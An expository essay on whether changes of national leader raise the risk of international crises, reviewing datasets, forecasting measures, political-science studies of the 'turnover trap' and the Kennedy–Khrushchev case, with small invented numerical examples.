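# Political transitions as periods of elevated risk in crisis forecasting

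## What a transition window is and what is claimed about it

A political transition is the passage of control over a national government from one leader to another. Officials, journalists and some scholars believe that a country is more exposed to its foreign rivals during a transition. If they are right, this affects crisis forecasting, which is the practice of estimating the probability of wars, armed confrontations and coups. A forecaster, whether an analyst, a statistical model or an AI system, should then raise the probability of a crisis as a handover approaches.

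Joe Biden gave the idea its best-known form on 19 October 2008, a little over two weeks before the election that made him vice president. "It will not be six months before the world tests Barack Obama," he told donors in Seattle, comparing the coming test to what John F. Kennedy had faced. He expected "a generated crisis", one that somebody would cause deliberately to test the new president. *Campaigns volley over Biden's warning* (Lane, 2008) reports that Biden was asking supporters to stand by Obama through decisions that would look wrong at first. John McCain's campaign turned the words into a television advertisement, but neither campaign disputed the prediction. The narrator of the Obama campaign's own advertisement agreed that a test was coming, and according to The Washington Times (2008) the campaign defended Biden by appealing to history.

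Biden did not say what would count as a test, and those who cited his prediction disagreed about when its six months began. The McCain Campaign's *McCain-Palin 2008 Launches New Television Ad* (2008) counts them from the election, so they end in early May 2009 and include eleven weeks when George W. Bush was still president. The columnist Austin Bay (2008) counted them from the inauguration, so they end in late July. A crisis in June would have proved Biden right only on Bay's dates.

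National security officials still repeat the claim at handovers. In November 2024 Mike Waltz, Donald Trump's choice for national security adviser, said that adversaries who saw "a time of opportunity" were wrong (West Hawaii Today, *Trump adviser vows unity over security during transition*, 2024). Two months later the outgoing adviser, Jake Sullivan, said at the United States Institute of Peace's *Passing the Baton 2025* (2025) that adversaries use a transition "to kind of get the drop on the United States". Others have applied the claim to longer periods. *How Much Should US Allies Worry About the US Mid-Term Elections?* (Ryan, 2026) applies it to an election in which the presidency was not at stake, and *The Lame-Duck Danger Zone* (The Steady State, 2026) applies it to the whole of a president's last two years. A claim that can cover eleven weeks, six months or two years is very hard to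 prove wrong, so any test of it must first specify the dates.

### Three kinds of transition and their dates

A transition window is a period around a change of national leader, with start and end dates that the analyst fixes in advance. This last condition is the most important, because an analyst who has already seen the crisis can choose dates that include it. Leader turnover is the replacement of one national leader by another, by any route. Windows differ in which part of the turnover they cover.

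The window opens on the day a new leader takes power. In the United States, that day is 20 January. Researchers also date transitions by when the new leader takes power. In *Number of leader transitions in the year*, a variable from the Swedish data collection QoG, a transition is counted in January if the old leader leaves in December and the successor arrives in January. No law or event closes the window, so its length is a choice. Six months, as in Biden's version, and a year are both defensible.

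A lame-duck period is when a leader or legislature still holds office but everyone knows they are leaving. In the United States, it usually means the time from election day to the inauguration, which in 2024–25 was 5 November to 20 January, or 76 days. This convention is slightly arbitrary. A second-term president cannot run again, so on a strict reading the lame-duck period starts at the second inauguration. That makes The Steady State's two-year period more reasonable than it first appears.

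In parliamentary systems, a transition window usually has no fixed closing date. Israel's opened on a known day, with the election of 27 October 2026, but its end depended on coalition talks. Bayer (2026) reported in *Caretaker role could limit Netanyahu but not rule out war with Iran* that experts expected Benjamin Netanyahu to face more constraints as caretaker prime minister while perhaps keeping the power to wage war. By 12 November, Gadi Eisenkot had the task of forming the next government, and opposition figures were accusing Netanyahu of withholding security information from Eisenkot, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel faces security tensions amid post-election uncertainty*.

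A succession crisis is a dispute over who should rule or whether the successor will be obeyed. It begins with a datable event, such as a death, a coup or a contested result, and ends when people stop contesting the outcome. That end can seldom be dated, so an analyst has to set a limit, such as twelve months. Succession crises overlap with irregular leadership change, the removal or installation of a leader in breach of the state's own rules. Policy documents often treat the two together, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) does, but either can occur without the other. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes the standard dataset of national leaders, which records separately how each leader entered and left office. If an assassin kills a president and the vice president takes over as the constitution provides,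 the dataset codes an irregular exit followed by a regular entry, and there may be no succession crisis. If an old autocrat dies of natural causes, nobody has broken a rule, but the struggle over who comes next may be severe.

### What leader turnover is not

Findings from two other bodies of research that use the word "transition" often get mixed into arguments about new leaders. One is power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958. It concerns shifts of strength between states and holds that major war is most likely when a rising, dissatisfied state draws level with the dominant one. That process takes decades and can span many changes of leader on both sides, so evidence for the theory gives no reason to expect higher risk around a particular change of leader.

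Regime change, a change in how a country chooses and constrains its rulers, usually happens separately from a change of leader, but the two sometimes coincide and so are easy to confuse. François Duvalier, Haiti's dictator, passed power to his son without altering the regime. Goemans and colleagues point out that the Cuban revolution of 1959 and the Iranian revolution of 1979 hardly register on the usual scale of democracy, because both countries were autocracies before and after. They also compared years in which one leader left irregularly and another entered irregularly with years in which a country crossed the line between democracy and autocracy. They found little overlap between the two groups, and almost 30% more cases in the first.

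The best-known claim about regime change and war is Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder's argument that states with weak institutions are especially likely to start wars partway through a transition to democracy. Narang and Nelson (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, found hardly any such states at war, and the statistical relationship depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. Even if the finding had held up, it would still be about institutions, which most changes of leader don't alter. But research on leader turnover could also mistake the effect of a single case for a general pattern, because wars are so rare.

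### Four premises

Biden's remark and its successors run together several claims that can come apart:

1. A transition weakens the country that goes through it, or makes its resolve and intentions harder for outsiders to read.
2. Rivals notice this and time their threats or attacks to it.
3. Crises are therefore more frequent inside transition windows than outside them.
4. The increase is large enough to change a forecast.

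The claim that a transition weakens a government is the easiest of these to support. An essay in Time calls the arrival of a new president a moment of "maximum vulnerability" and bases this on staffing. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 noted that the new administration did not have its team on the job until six months after taking office. Obama, Trump and Biden each took office with nominees for fewer than half of the top security posts that need Senate confirmation. These gaps are real, but the essay's main historical cases are the secession of the southern states in 1860–61, the banking crisis of 1933 and the failed Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, which the United States itself sponsored. All three may show a government handling trouble badly during a handover, but none shows a foreign rival timing its actions to exploit the handover.

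Sullivan's examples have the same defect. He illustrated the danger of the 2024–25 transition with the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria, the declaration of martial law in South Korea, the negotiations over Gaza and a deadly terrorist attack on 1 January. All of them fell inside the window, and they surely made the handover harder. But Syrian rebels overthrew Assad, and South Korea's own president declared martial law. Showing that anyone involved took the American transition into account would require separate evidence.

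So the first premise can be true and the rest false. A rival may see the weakness and decide to wait, for instance because it expects better terms from the next president. If some rivals hurry while others hold back, the transition affects when they act but does not raise the number of crises inside the window. An opponent who cannot tell whether a new leader will fight may probe to find out, or may think probing too dangerous. The turnover trap is the version of the claim that relies most on this uncertainty. It holds that a new leader's wish to look tough and a rival's wish to find out whether that leader will fight together raise the risk of war, even if the new leader is not weak. However, Binghamton University's *Turnover test* (2026), a summary of recent research on the trap, says that whether it appears depends heavily on domestic politics and on the kind of leader who has taken office.

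Crises could also be more frequent inside windows even if rivals do not time their actions to coincide with them. The country in transition may start the crises itself. *When the White House changes hands, it is a dangerous time* (Good Authority, 2016) gives the example of George H. W. Bush, who committed thousands of ground troops to Somalia between losing the 1992 election and leaving office. The conflict may also cause the transition, which is then called endogenous. If a government falls because it is losing a war, any fighting that follows is inside the new leader's window even though it began earlier. A count of crises alone cannot distinguish these cases from the one Biden described.

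### Counting crises and scoring forecasts

To test the premises, researchers need a definition of a crisis that does not depend on newspaper headlines. Most use the militarized interstate dispute. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* defines this as a united set of incidents involving the "threat, display or use of military force short of war" by one state, explicitly directed at another state's government, forces, property or territory. The data cover 1816 to 2014 and contain roughly 300 disputes for 1993–2001, or about 33 a year worldwide. A threat is enough to qualify, but both parties must be states. None of the four events on Sullivan's list was a militarized dispute between the United States and another state. The coding can also be wrong. In one round of checks, the project investigated reports about nearly 150 disputes and changed 74 of them.

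Most pairs of states never have disputes, but a few have them repeatedly. The usual unit of analysis is therefore one of these few pairs, called a rival dyad, such as India and Pakistan. Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2006), in *The New Rivalry Dataset*, identify rival dyads largely by how close together in time their disputes occur. Goertz and Diehl had earlier found that enduring rivals are, at the extreme, almost eight times as likely to have a war as two states in an isolated conflict. The *CBM Dataset Manual*, a guide to data on confidence-building measures, gives 290 pairs for the dispute-based list and 173 for another list of "strategic" rivalries. The choice of list can therefore greatly change the sample in a study of new leaders.

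Most studies take their data on leaders from Archigos. Its original version covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and 3,025 leaders, of whom 18% entered irregularly. Goemans and colleagues coded the person who actually held power. This was normally the prime minister in a parliamentary system and the president in a presidential one, but they also coded Rafael Trujillo as leader of the Dominican Republic for the years when someone else was formally president. The median leader stayed in office for 729 days, so a six-month window covers a quarter of a typical leader's time in office, and some crises will fall inside it by chance.

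The relevant base rate is how often an event happens in comparable periods, before anyone considers a special circumstance. Leader turnover has a base rate too. A later version of the data, in the conflict-research software package peacesciencer, has 3,409 leader entries in *Archigos* and 14,707 country-years in *Archigos Yearly Leader Turnover*. That is about 23 entries per 100 country-years, so an average country gets a new leader somewhat less often than every four years.

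Relative risk is the rate of an event inside a window divided by its rate outside. If a rival dyad has disputes in 3% of half-years that follow a change of leader and in 2% of other half-years, the relative risk is 1.5. The ratio can also compare kinds of leader. *The Sources of Presidential Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Calin and Prins 2015) cites a test of Biden's remark which found that a 70-year-old leader was on average 26% more likely to become a target than a 40-year-old, a relative risk of 1.26. This is the opposite of what people worried about a youthful president would expect.

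A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of 100 disputes forecast at 10%, about ten should occur, and if twenty do, the forecasts were too low. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does.

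With these, the fourth premise can be checked by arithmetic. In the dyad above, a new leader raises the chance of a dispute from 2% to 3%. A forecaster who ignores the transition and says 2% does worse than one who says 3%, but on average by only 0.0001 on the Brier score, the square of the one-point error. For a pair of states with a 20% chance of a dispute in an ordinary half-year, the same relative risk gives 30%, and ignoring the transition worsens the score by 0.01, a hundred times as much. A government may still want to prepare for the 3% case. Ryan makes this kind of argument in calling aggression around the American midterms a low-probability, high-impact scenario, and the argument would hold even if the election had not raised the probability at all.

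## Whether rivals test new leaders

Biden's prediction depends on what a rival expects a new leader to do. The rival might expect her to give way because a leader who has just taken office cannot risk a fight. Or it might not know what she will do and challenge her to find out. Political scientists have developed both ideas into theories. Either theory can explain an early challenge, but the two predict different responses from the new leader.

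### The inexperience argument and the turnover trap

The inexperience argument comes from *Attracting Trouble* (Gelpi and Grieco, 2001). A leader can lose support at home by resisting a foreign threat or by giving in to it. Gelpi and Grieco argue that an inexperienced leader may lose more by resisting than an experienced one would, whether she runs a democracy or an autocracy. Over time she loses less by resisting and becomes more likely to do so. Rivals anticipate this and make their demands early. The argument doesn't require either side to be uncertain or mistaken, because the rival expects the new leader to concede and she does. It would also explain why powerful democracies attract challenges at all. They change leaders more often than autocracies do, so they more often have an inexperienced one. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), a study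 of ancient China, also starts from the domestic constraints that new leaders face, whatever their absolute strength.

In *The Turnover Trap*, Wolford (2007) assumes that leaders differ in resolve, meaning their willingness to fight rather than concede, and that only the leader knows her own. A leader who would rather concede has a reason to hide it, because a rival that sees her give way once will probably demand more later. So she may bluff, and the rival may call the bluff. Amanda Licht, a political scientist who has worked on the theory with Wolford, told Binghamton University that this is a trap because neither leader wants a war. The rival wants the large concessions that a weak newcomer might make, and the newcomer fears what will follow if the rival learns she is weak, so both take risks that they would avoid if they knew each other better.

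The trap requires that reputations belong to leaders. If rivals judge states rather than their leaders, a new president inherits the predecessor's reputation, and a challenge would reveal little. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, propose a middle position, in which reputations attach more strongly to leaders who have more influence. On that view, a president who controls foreign policy is more worth testing than a prime minister who needs the agreement of four coalition partners.

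### A worked example

A small model shows why the theory does not settle whether new leaders face more challenges or fewer. Suppose that a rival is considering a demand on a new leader. It gains 10 if she concedes, loses 15 if she resists, and gets 0 if it does nothing. If *p* is the probability that she concedes, the challenge is worth

10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 15,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.6.

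Now suppose that 70% of new leaders are irresolute, meaning they would concede if only this dispute were at stake, and that the rival cannot tell which ones they are. If all the irresolute leaders concede, *p* is 0.7, the challenge is worth 2.5 and the rival goes ahead. But if 30% of them bluff to build a reputation for toughness, *p* falls to 0.49, the challenge is worth −2.75 and the rival leaves the new leader alone. The rival stops challenging once more than one in seven irresolute leaders bluffs.

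If a rival learns whether a leader is resolute after she has been in office for some years, it challenges the 70 in every 100 established leaders who are irresolute and avoids the other 30. The irresolute leaders concede because they no longer have a reputation to protect. If new leaders never bluff, the rival challenges all 100 of them, so turnover raises the number of challenges from 70 to 100. If enough of them bluff, the rival challenges none, and turnover lowers the number from 70 to zero. Which case applies depends only on how many irresolute new leaders bluff, and outsiders cannot observe that beforehand.

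A rival may also challenge a leader to learn whether she is resolute. If a leader who concedes today will also concede to a second demand later, her first concession is worth 20 to the rival, and the break-even probability falls from 0.6 to 15/35, or about 0.43. A 49% chance of success is then high enough to justify a challenge, at least compared with never challenging her. But the prospect of a second demand also gives an irresolute leader a stronger reason to bluff, and resistance doesn't prove that a leader is resolute. Of the 51 leaders in 100 who resist, 30 are resolute and 21 are bluffing, so a rival that has met resistance should still put the chance that the leader is irresolute at 41%.

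The example takes the share of bluffers as given and ignores the possibility that the leader will lose office. Wolford's full model drops both simplifications. Successive leaders of a state may differ in resolve, and a leader's chance of being replaced depends on how she bargains and how any conflict turns out. The rival then has to consider who would come next, since a concession that brings down the government may be worth little if a more resolute successor takes over. The leader has to consider whether she will stay in office long enough to benefit from a reputation. The current probability of conflict depends on a leader's time in office, her prospects of losing it and the expected behaviour of her successors, so the theory does not assign one fixed effect to a change of leader.

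### How often rivals challenge new leaders

Gelpi and Grieco tested the inexperience argument on crises that began between 1918 and 1992. They found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to be the targets of militarized challenges, and that the shorter tenure of democratic leaders helped explain the difference. This evidence is fairly indirect, because democracies and autocracies differ in many ways besides leaders' tenure, and any of these might attract or deter a rival.

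Bak and Palmer (2010) tested Biden's remark more directly. They found that older leaders were at higher risk and that the effect of time in office depended on age. According to Calin and Prins, a 40-year-old leader's risk of becoming a target was about 41% higher after six years in office than after one month, while a 75-year-old's was about 6% lower. A young leader was therefore safer in the first month, the reverse of what Biden told the donors in Seattle. If the effect changes evenly with age, it disappears at about 70. Obama took office at 47 and Biden at 78, so Biden was a slightly better candidate for an early test.

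It isn't obvious why age should matter this much. Bak and Palmer reasoned that challengers pick the target they expect to give way, whatever its leader's age. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager point out in *Leader age and international conflict* (2024) that research in biology and psychology has tended to find that aggression declines through adult life. But Horowitz and colleagues (2005), whose work Calin and Prins also summarize, found that older leaders were more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. They suggested that older leaders are in a hurry to build a legacy. If so, old leaders may have provoked some of the disputes in which they appear as targets.

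Biden's claim looks stronger when the United States is considered alone. Potter's *Does Experience Matter?* (2007) found that the United States becomes less likely to be involved in an international crisis as an administration gains time in office. This contradicts both the idea that newly elected presidents enjoy a honeymoon with few foreign crises and the idea that presidents seek out crises to win votes. According to Calin and Prins, however, the pattern did not hold for the leaders of Israel or the United Kingdom.

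Potter's explanation also does not require anyone to test the president. New American administrations have vacant posts, unsettled procedures and few working relationships with foreign governments, so they misjudge situations and other governments misread them. Harry Truman, for example, came to office in 1945 unaware of the tacit understandings Franklin Roosevelt had reached with Stalin, and took a harder line with the Soviet Union than he might have otherwise. An early crisis caused by such misunderstandings would count towards Potter's result even though no rival had planned it.

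Calin and Prins argue that time in office is a poor measure of experience and that what a president did beforehand matters more. They sorted presidents from 1918 to 2001 into those with no executive experience, those who had held state office, such as governors, and those who had held federal office, such as vice presidents and cabinet members. Presidents with more experience had fewer disputes, and the effect was stronger for disputes in which the United States was the target than for those it started. But few presidents of the period lacked such experience. Warren Harding had been a lieutenant governor, and Harry Truman had been vice president for 82 days. The only presidents without it were John F. Kennedy and, depending on how one classes a supreme military commander, Dwight Eisenhower. Both held office at the height of the Cold War, so it would be hard to separate the effect of their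 inexperience from that of the period.

The largest of these studies gives little support to the idea that rivals single out new leaders. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, examined 156,514 leader-months across 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. In any given month, a leader's chance of becoming the original target of a dispute was between 1% and 2%. Their coefficients imply that a democratic leader's odds of being targeted are about 4% higher after four years than on arrival and about 7% lower after ten, while an autocrat's are about 1% higher after ten. For events this rare, changes in odds are almost the same as changes in probability, so the relative risks are all very close to 1.

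Time in office made much more difference to whether leaders started disputes. On the same coefficients, an autocrat's chance of starting one rises by about 43% over the first ten years, while a democratic leader's falls by about 26%. For disputes that turned violent, the democratic leader's chance falls by about 24% in the first four years. So a democracy with a new leader may be at greater risk of a crisis, but because the leader is more likely to start a dispute. The decline among democratic leaders is less secure than the rise among autocrats. When Valenzuela Correa and Smith compared each country with itself and allowed for differences between years, the decline was no longer statistically significant for disputes in general (p = 0.18) and was borderline for violent ones (p = 0.055).

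They attribute the rise among autocrats to the small group of backers who keep an autocrat in power. The autocrat rewards them with money and privileges, and gradually replaces the ones she distrusts. If she would trust one in ten potential backers and has a 50% chance in each period of detecting any untrustworthy one, their formula gives a backer a 55% chance of keeping the position at the start and an 89% chance after five periods. Backers who are sure of their rewards stay loyal even after a failure abroad. Saddam Hussein, who had ruled for more than a decade, survived his defeat in Kuwait, whereas Anthony Eden had to resign over the Suez Crisis, which broke out about 18 months after he became Britain's prime minister.

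In the same model, long-serving autocrats spend more on their backers and less on fighting, so rivals should challenge them more as the years pass, which is the opposite of Gelpi and Grieco's prediction. The data do not clearly show this increase either (p = 0.15 for any effect of tenure on an autocrat's risk of becoming a target).

An average over all new leaders could hide differences between them. In rivalries since 1945 in which the target had an elected leader, only leaders to the right of their predecessors faced a risk of militarized challenge that started high and then declined. One explanation is that a rival has most to fear from a newcomer who seems more hawkish than the last leader. It may want to show its resolve before relations get worse, or to take what it can before the newcomer gains experience. Because it expects bad relations anyway, it has little to lose from an early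 confrontation. If the newcomer seems more dovish, a challenge could spoil a promising relationship and might push a leader anxious about her reputation into fighting. On this account, rivals move early against the leaders they expect to be tough, which reverses the inexperience argument. However, a party's left-right position is only a rough guide to how hawkish its leader is.

### How new leaders respond

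The turnover trap is a claim about war, so a better test may be whether disputes escalate once they have begun. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, argue that earlier researchers missed the most serious cases by trying to observe leaders suffering consequences for backing down, because leaders who expect severe consequences avoid getting into that position. Wu and Wolford looked instead at whether militarized disputes escalated to the use of force. The probability of escalation was high soon after a change of leader and then declined, provided that the two sides could reasonably expect further disputes. That condition matters because a reputation is worth fighting for only if someone will act on it later. They found the same pattern after regime change, which suggests that a new regime can also make a rival uncertain about a state's resolve.

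Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, then asked which changes of leader produce the trap. They studied strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007 and reasoned that a trap requires both real uncertainty about the new leader's resolve and an expectation that she will stay in office for some time. A democratic leader from the same party as her predecessor creates little uncertainty, because rivals expect her to serve the same voters in much the same way. An autocrat who has overthrown the old regime is harder to predict but may not last, and a rival gains little from testing someone who could be gone within months.

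Both conditions hold for a democratic leader from a different party and for an autocrat who inherits the predecessor's coalition, either as a deputy or, in many royal successions, as a son. This kind of autocrat is secure at home and freer than a democratic successor to change course abroad. Wu and colleagues found that escalation became less likely over a leader's tenure only in these two groups.

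Licht's examples are Bashar al-Assad, who inherited power in Syria from his father in 2000, and the threats Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un exchanged in 2017. Binghamton University describes that exchange as one between a democratic challenger and an autocratic heir. It illustrates bluster on both sides, though it did not lead to war.

Uncertainty should also make disputes harder to settle. *Militarized Disputes, Uncertainty, and Leader Tenure* (Smith and Spaniel 2019) presents a bargaining model in which a state makes repeated offers to an opponent whose resolve it has to work out. The more certain the state is of that resolve, the shorter and less intense the fighting. Smith and Spaniel estimated that crises involving new leaders are 25.3% more likely to last one month than crises involving more experienced ones. This fits the trap and helps separate it from the inexperience argument, since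 disputes should be shorter if new leaders simply gave in sooner.

Qi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Leadership transition, ally restraints, and target state resistance*, studied how states with allies committed to supporting them responded to challenges between 1920 and 2014. They counted a target as resisting if it used force or went to war. Targets that changed leaders in the year of the challenge were more likely to resist, and so were targets whose leader had come to power irregularly. Gelpi and Grieco's argument implies the reverse. Having a powerful ally made resistance less likely in years with a change of leader but more likely in other years. Qi and colleagues suggest that a new leader who depends on an ally listens when it urges restraint because the leader cannot risk losing its support.

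Qi and colleagues also estimated a two-stage model, to account for researchers seeing responses only from states that a rival chose to challenge. In this model, a change of leader in the target state also made a challenge more likely. The two results seem hard to reconcile, because in the worked example a rival that expects more resistance challenges less. Both could occur if rivals value what they will learn from a challenge, or if they underestimate how tough new leaders are. Both could also result from how the study recorded dates. It marked a change of leader if it happened in the same calendar year as the challenge. If a rival attacks in March and the government falls in November, the case counts as a challenge during a transition, even though the old leader resisted the attack and may have lost power because of it. Qi and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that some of the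 resistance comes from outgoing leaders gambling on a success abroad. The study therefore shows that challenges, resistance and turnover tend to occur in the same year, but not that the turnover came first.

### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once we compare what each group of researchers counted.

| Study | Cases | Event counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gelpi and Grieco | Democracies and autocracies, 1918–1992 | A rival starts a crisis against the leader's state |
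| Bak and Palmer | Leaders of many countries | The leader's state is the target of a militarized dispute |
| Potter | US presidents | The United States is in a crisis, whoever started it |
| Calin and Prins | US presidents, 1918–2001 | The United States is in a dispute; target and initiator also analysed separately |
| Valenzuela Correa and Smith | 178 countries, 1840–2014, by month | The leader's state starts a dispute, or is the target of one |
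| Wu and Wolford | Militarized disputes | A dispute escalates to the use of force |
| Wu and colleagues | Strategic rivals, 1918–2007 | A dispute escalates |
| Smith and Spaniel | Militarized disputes | How long a dispute lasts |
| Qi and colleagues | Challenged states with allies, 1920–2014 | The target responds with force |

The most important difference is between onset, the start of a dispute, and escalation, what happens afterwards. A change of leader can push them in opposite directions. To extend the worked example, suppose that each of 100 new leaders faces two rivals, the cautious one described above and a bolder one that loses only 8 if the leader resists. The bolder rival needs only an 8/18, or about 44%, chance of success. If no leader bluffs, both rivals challenge every leader, and 60 of the 200 disputes meet resistance. If 30% of the irresolute leaders bluff, only the bolder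 rival still challenges, so there are 100 disputes, but a larger share of them, 51, meet resistance.

Bluffing has halved the number of disputes but raised the share that meet resistance from 30% to 51%, so the number of confrontations in which neither side backs down has not changed much. A researcher could correctly conclude that bluffing had made new leaders safer by counting disputes, or more dangerous to deal with by studying escalation.

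Researchers also differ in what they count as a conflict. Global studies had found that a leader's age mattered and experience did not. In a working paper, *Leadership Experience and American Foreign Policy Crises* (2007), Potter attributes the contrast with those studies to the difference between an international crisis and a militarized dispute. Scholars usually reserve "crisis" for cases in which leaders see a serious threat and a heightened chance of fighting. A militarized dispute can be much smaller, such as a patrol boat firing a warning shot at a foreign vessel. A local commander may cause such an incident without considering who has just become president on the other side. Including many of these incidents in a list of conflicts will make any effect of new leaders look weaker.

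Pooling different kinds of turnover can hide an effect completely. If a change of leader raises the risk by half in 40% of cases and lowers it by a third in the other 60%, the average relative risk is exactly 1. Valenzuela Correa and Smith separate democracies from autocracies, but not hawks from doves or a new party from an old one. They also fit a smooth curve to a leader's whole tenure, which can last for decades, so a burst of tests confined to the first six months would barely change the curve. Their result is good evidence against a large, lasting rise in the risk that new leaders become targets, but weaker evidence against a short one.

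These choices would have affected a forecast made on the day Obama took office. Obama came from a different party than George W. Bush, so Wu and colleagues would place him in one of their two dangerous groups. But he stood to the left of Bush, and the evidence about hawks and doves suggests that he should not have expected an early challenge. He was also young enough for Bak and Palmer's estimates to imply a lower risk at the start of his presidency than later. The forecasts are compatible because the danger that Wu and colleagues identify arises only after a dispute has begun. A careful forecaster would have left the probability of a new dispute about the same and raised the probability that any dispute would turn violent.

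### Khrushchev and Kennedy, 1961–62

People who think rivals test new leaders early often cite Kennedy, as Biden did in 2008. Kennedy took office on 20 January 1961, aged 43, after fourteen years in Congress but with no experience in an executive post. The Bay of Pigs landing failed in April. At a meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 June, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year. The Soviets held that this treaty would end Western rights of access to West Berlin. East Germany began to close the border and build the Berlin Wall on 13 August. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

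Judged by dates alone, the Kennedy case gives mixed support to the claim that rivals test new leaders. A six-month window from his inauguration includes Khrushchev's threat in Vienna, and a twelve-month window also includes the Berlin Wall. The Cuban missile crisis came 21 months into his presidency, too late to fall within a new leader's first months under any reasonable definition.

Khrushchev's ultimatum to Kennedy over Berlin largely repeated one he had issued in November 1958, with a six-month deadline, when Eisenhower had been president for nearly six years. So the Soviet Union wanted to change Berlin's status whoever was president, and was willing to threaten an experienced one to do it. Kennedy's arrival may have affected the timing. After a summit in Paris collapsed in May 1960, Khrushchev put off the Berlin question until Eisenhower had a successor, so the renewed threat was partly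 a delayed one.

Some evidence suggests that Khrushchev also thought Kennedy weak, but much of what people quote comes from Americans. Calin and Prins recount that Kennedy's opponents blamed his inexperience for letting Khrushchev control the meeting in Vienna, and that, according to some, a belief that Kennedy was diffident encouraged the decision to send missiles to Cuba. Kennedy himself left Vienna thinking that the Bay of Pigs had made a poor impression on Khrushchev. But Khrushchev had other reasons to send the missiles, which would help protect Cuba from another invasion and offset a large American lead in long-range nuclear weapons. A more experienced president would also have had that lead, but might have avoided the failed invasion.

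Kennedy's response fits the turnover trap better than the inexperience argument. On 25 July 1961 he asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence and for authority to call up reserves, rather than conceding over West Berlin. A new leader with a reputation to build should act this way, whether or not the toughness is real. But Kennedy also let the wall stand. Moscow could have seen this as firmness, because Western troops stayed in Berlin, or as a concession, because they did nothing to stop the East Germans, and a rival learns from a test only if it can tell which response it got.

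If Khrushchev saw a concession, the missiles were a second demand on a leader who had given way once. If he saw resistance, he could still have thought Kennedy was bluffing, as the 41% in the worked example illustrates. The turnover trap is consistent with the missiles in both cases, so they are not much evidence for it.

The case is just as hard to place in the statistical studies. Kennedy's election changed the party in power, which is one of the two dangerous types of turnover that Wu and colleagues identified. A researcher who measures hawkishness by party would class Kennedy as more dovish than Eisenhower and expect no early challenge. But Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that Eisenhower had let the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, so Khrushchev had good reason to expect a hawk.

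## Why rivals sometimes wait

Khrushchev put off the Berlin question for about a year before raising it with Kennedy. For most of that year, the approaching change of president made a Soviet challenge less likely. This complicates the second premise, that rivals time their threats or attacks to a transition, because a rival can also wait until the transition is over.

The studies of new leaders deal mostly with completed turnover, but in 1960 Khrushchev was responding to expected turnover, the prospect that a sitting leader would soon leave office.

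### The cost of keeping the peace

The political scientist Robert Schub set out the main argument for waiting in *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (2020). He starts from the idea that war is a failure of bargaining. Both sides are likely to lose more from war than they gain, so two states that dispute a territory should be able to find a division of it, or a payment, that both prefer to fighting. But keeping the peace with a hostile neighbour means paying for an army large enough to deter it, and the more a state pays, the fewer settlements it will prefer to war. If the cost is high enough, the state may prefer attacking to an endless arms race.

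According to The World, a radio programme whose newsletter covered the article, Schub holds that these costs vary mainly because leaders change. If the neighbour's leader may soon leave office, the future cost of peace is uncertain. The state could spend less if the successor were conciliatory. It would have to spend more if the successor were more hostile, but it could then fight the war it was already considering, using the weapons it had bought in the meantime.

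In an invented example, a state is planning over two five-year periods. Peace is worth 10 per period before the cost of arms, which is 6 under the neighbour's present leader, leaving 4. War settles the dispute for good and is worth 5 for each remaining period, after allowing for the damage. If the leader is certain to stay, attacking now is worth 10, attacking after one period is worth 9 and never attacking is worth 8, so the state attacks now.

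Suppose instead that the leader is certain to leave after the first period. The successor is equally likely to be conciliatory, which cuts the cost of arms to 2, or hostile, which raises it to 10. The average cost is still 6. But the state can keep the peace with a conciliatory successor, which is worth 8, and attack a hostile one, which is worth 5. Waiting is therefore worth

4 + ½(8) + ½(5) = 10.5,

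which is slightly better than attacking now. Making the hostile successor even more expensive to deter would not change the answer, because the state would attack that successor anyway. Schub's own result also holds when the expected cost of peace does not fall, according to PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace*, another summary of the article. He attributes this to the fact that a change in these costs affects the two sides unequally, which the example leaves out.

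Waiting beats attacking only when the chance that the leader will leave is above two in three. The prospect of a new leader also makes no difference if arms cost little. With an arms cost of 3, peace is worth 7 per period, and the state would not attack even if the present leader were certain to stay.

Schub tested the argument on pairs of rivals, using military spending to measure the cost of peace and a country's past turnover to estimate how soon it was likely to change leaders next. The World reports that when a country spent heavily on its military and had changed leaders twice in the past ten years, its rival was about two percentage points less likely to go to war with it in a given year than if the country had not changed leaders at all. When military spending was low, turnover had no measurable effect, which the argument also predicts.

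The significance of a two-percentage-point drop in the annual risk of war depends on the base rate. A fall from 3% a year to 1% would cut the chance of at least one war in a decade from 26% to 10%. A fall from 10% to 8% would cut it only from 65% to 57%. Wars are rare even between rivals, so the first case is probably more realistic.

But Schub compared countries with different records of turnover, and countries that often change leaders differ from the rest in other ways. More of them are democracies, for instance. We also can't infer from his result what happens in the months around a particular handover, because two six-month windows make up only a tenth of a decade. Suppose the risk of war is 3% a year for a country that has kept the same leader and averages 1% for one that has changed leaders twice. The second country's risk could still be 2.5% a year inside the windows and about 0.8%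 outside them. New leaders would then face about three times the usual risk, but the country would still be safer overall for changing leaders often.

### Leaders who may lose office

In *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) came closer to measuring expected turnover directly by estimating each leader's yearly chance of losing office. Leaders with a higher chance of losing office were less likely to become the target of an international crisis.

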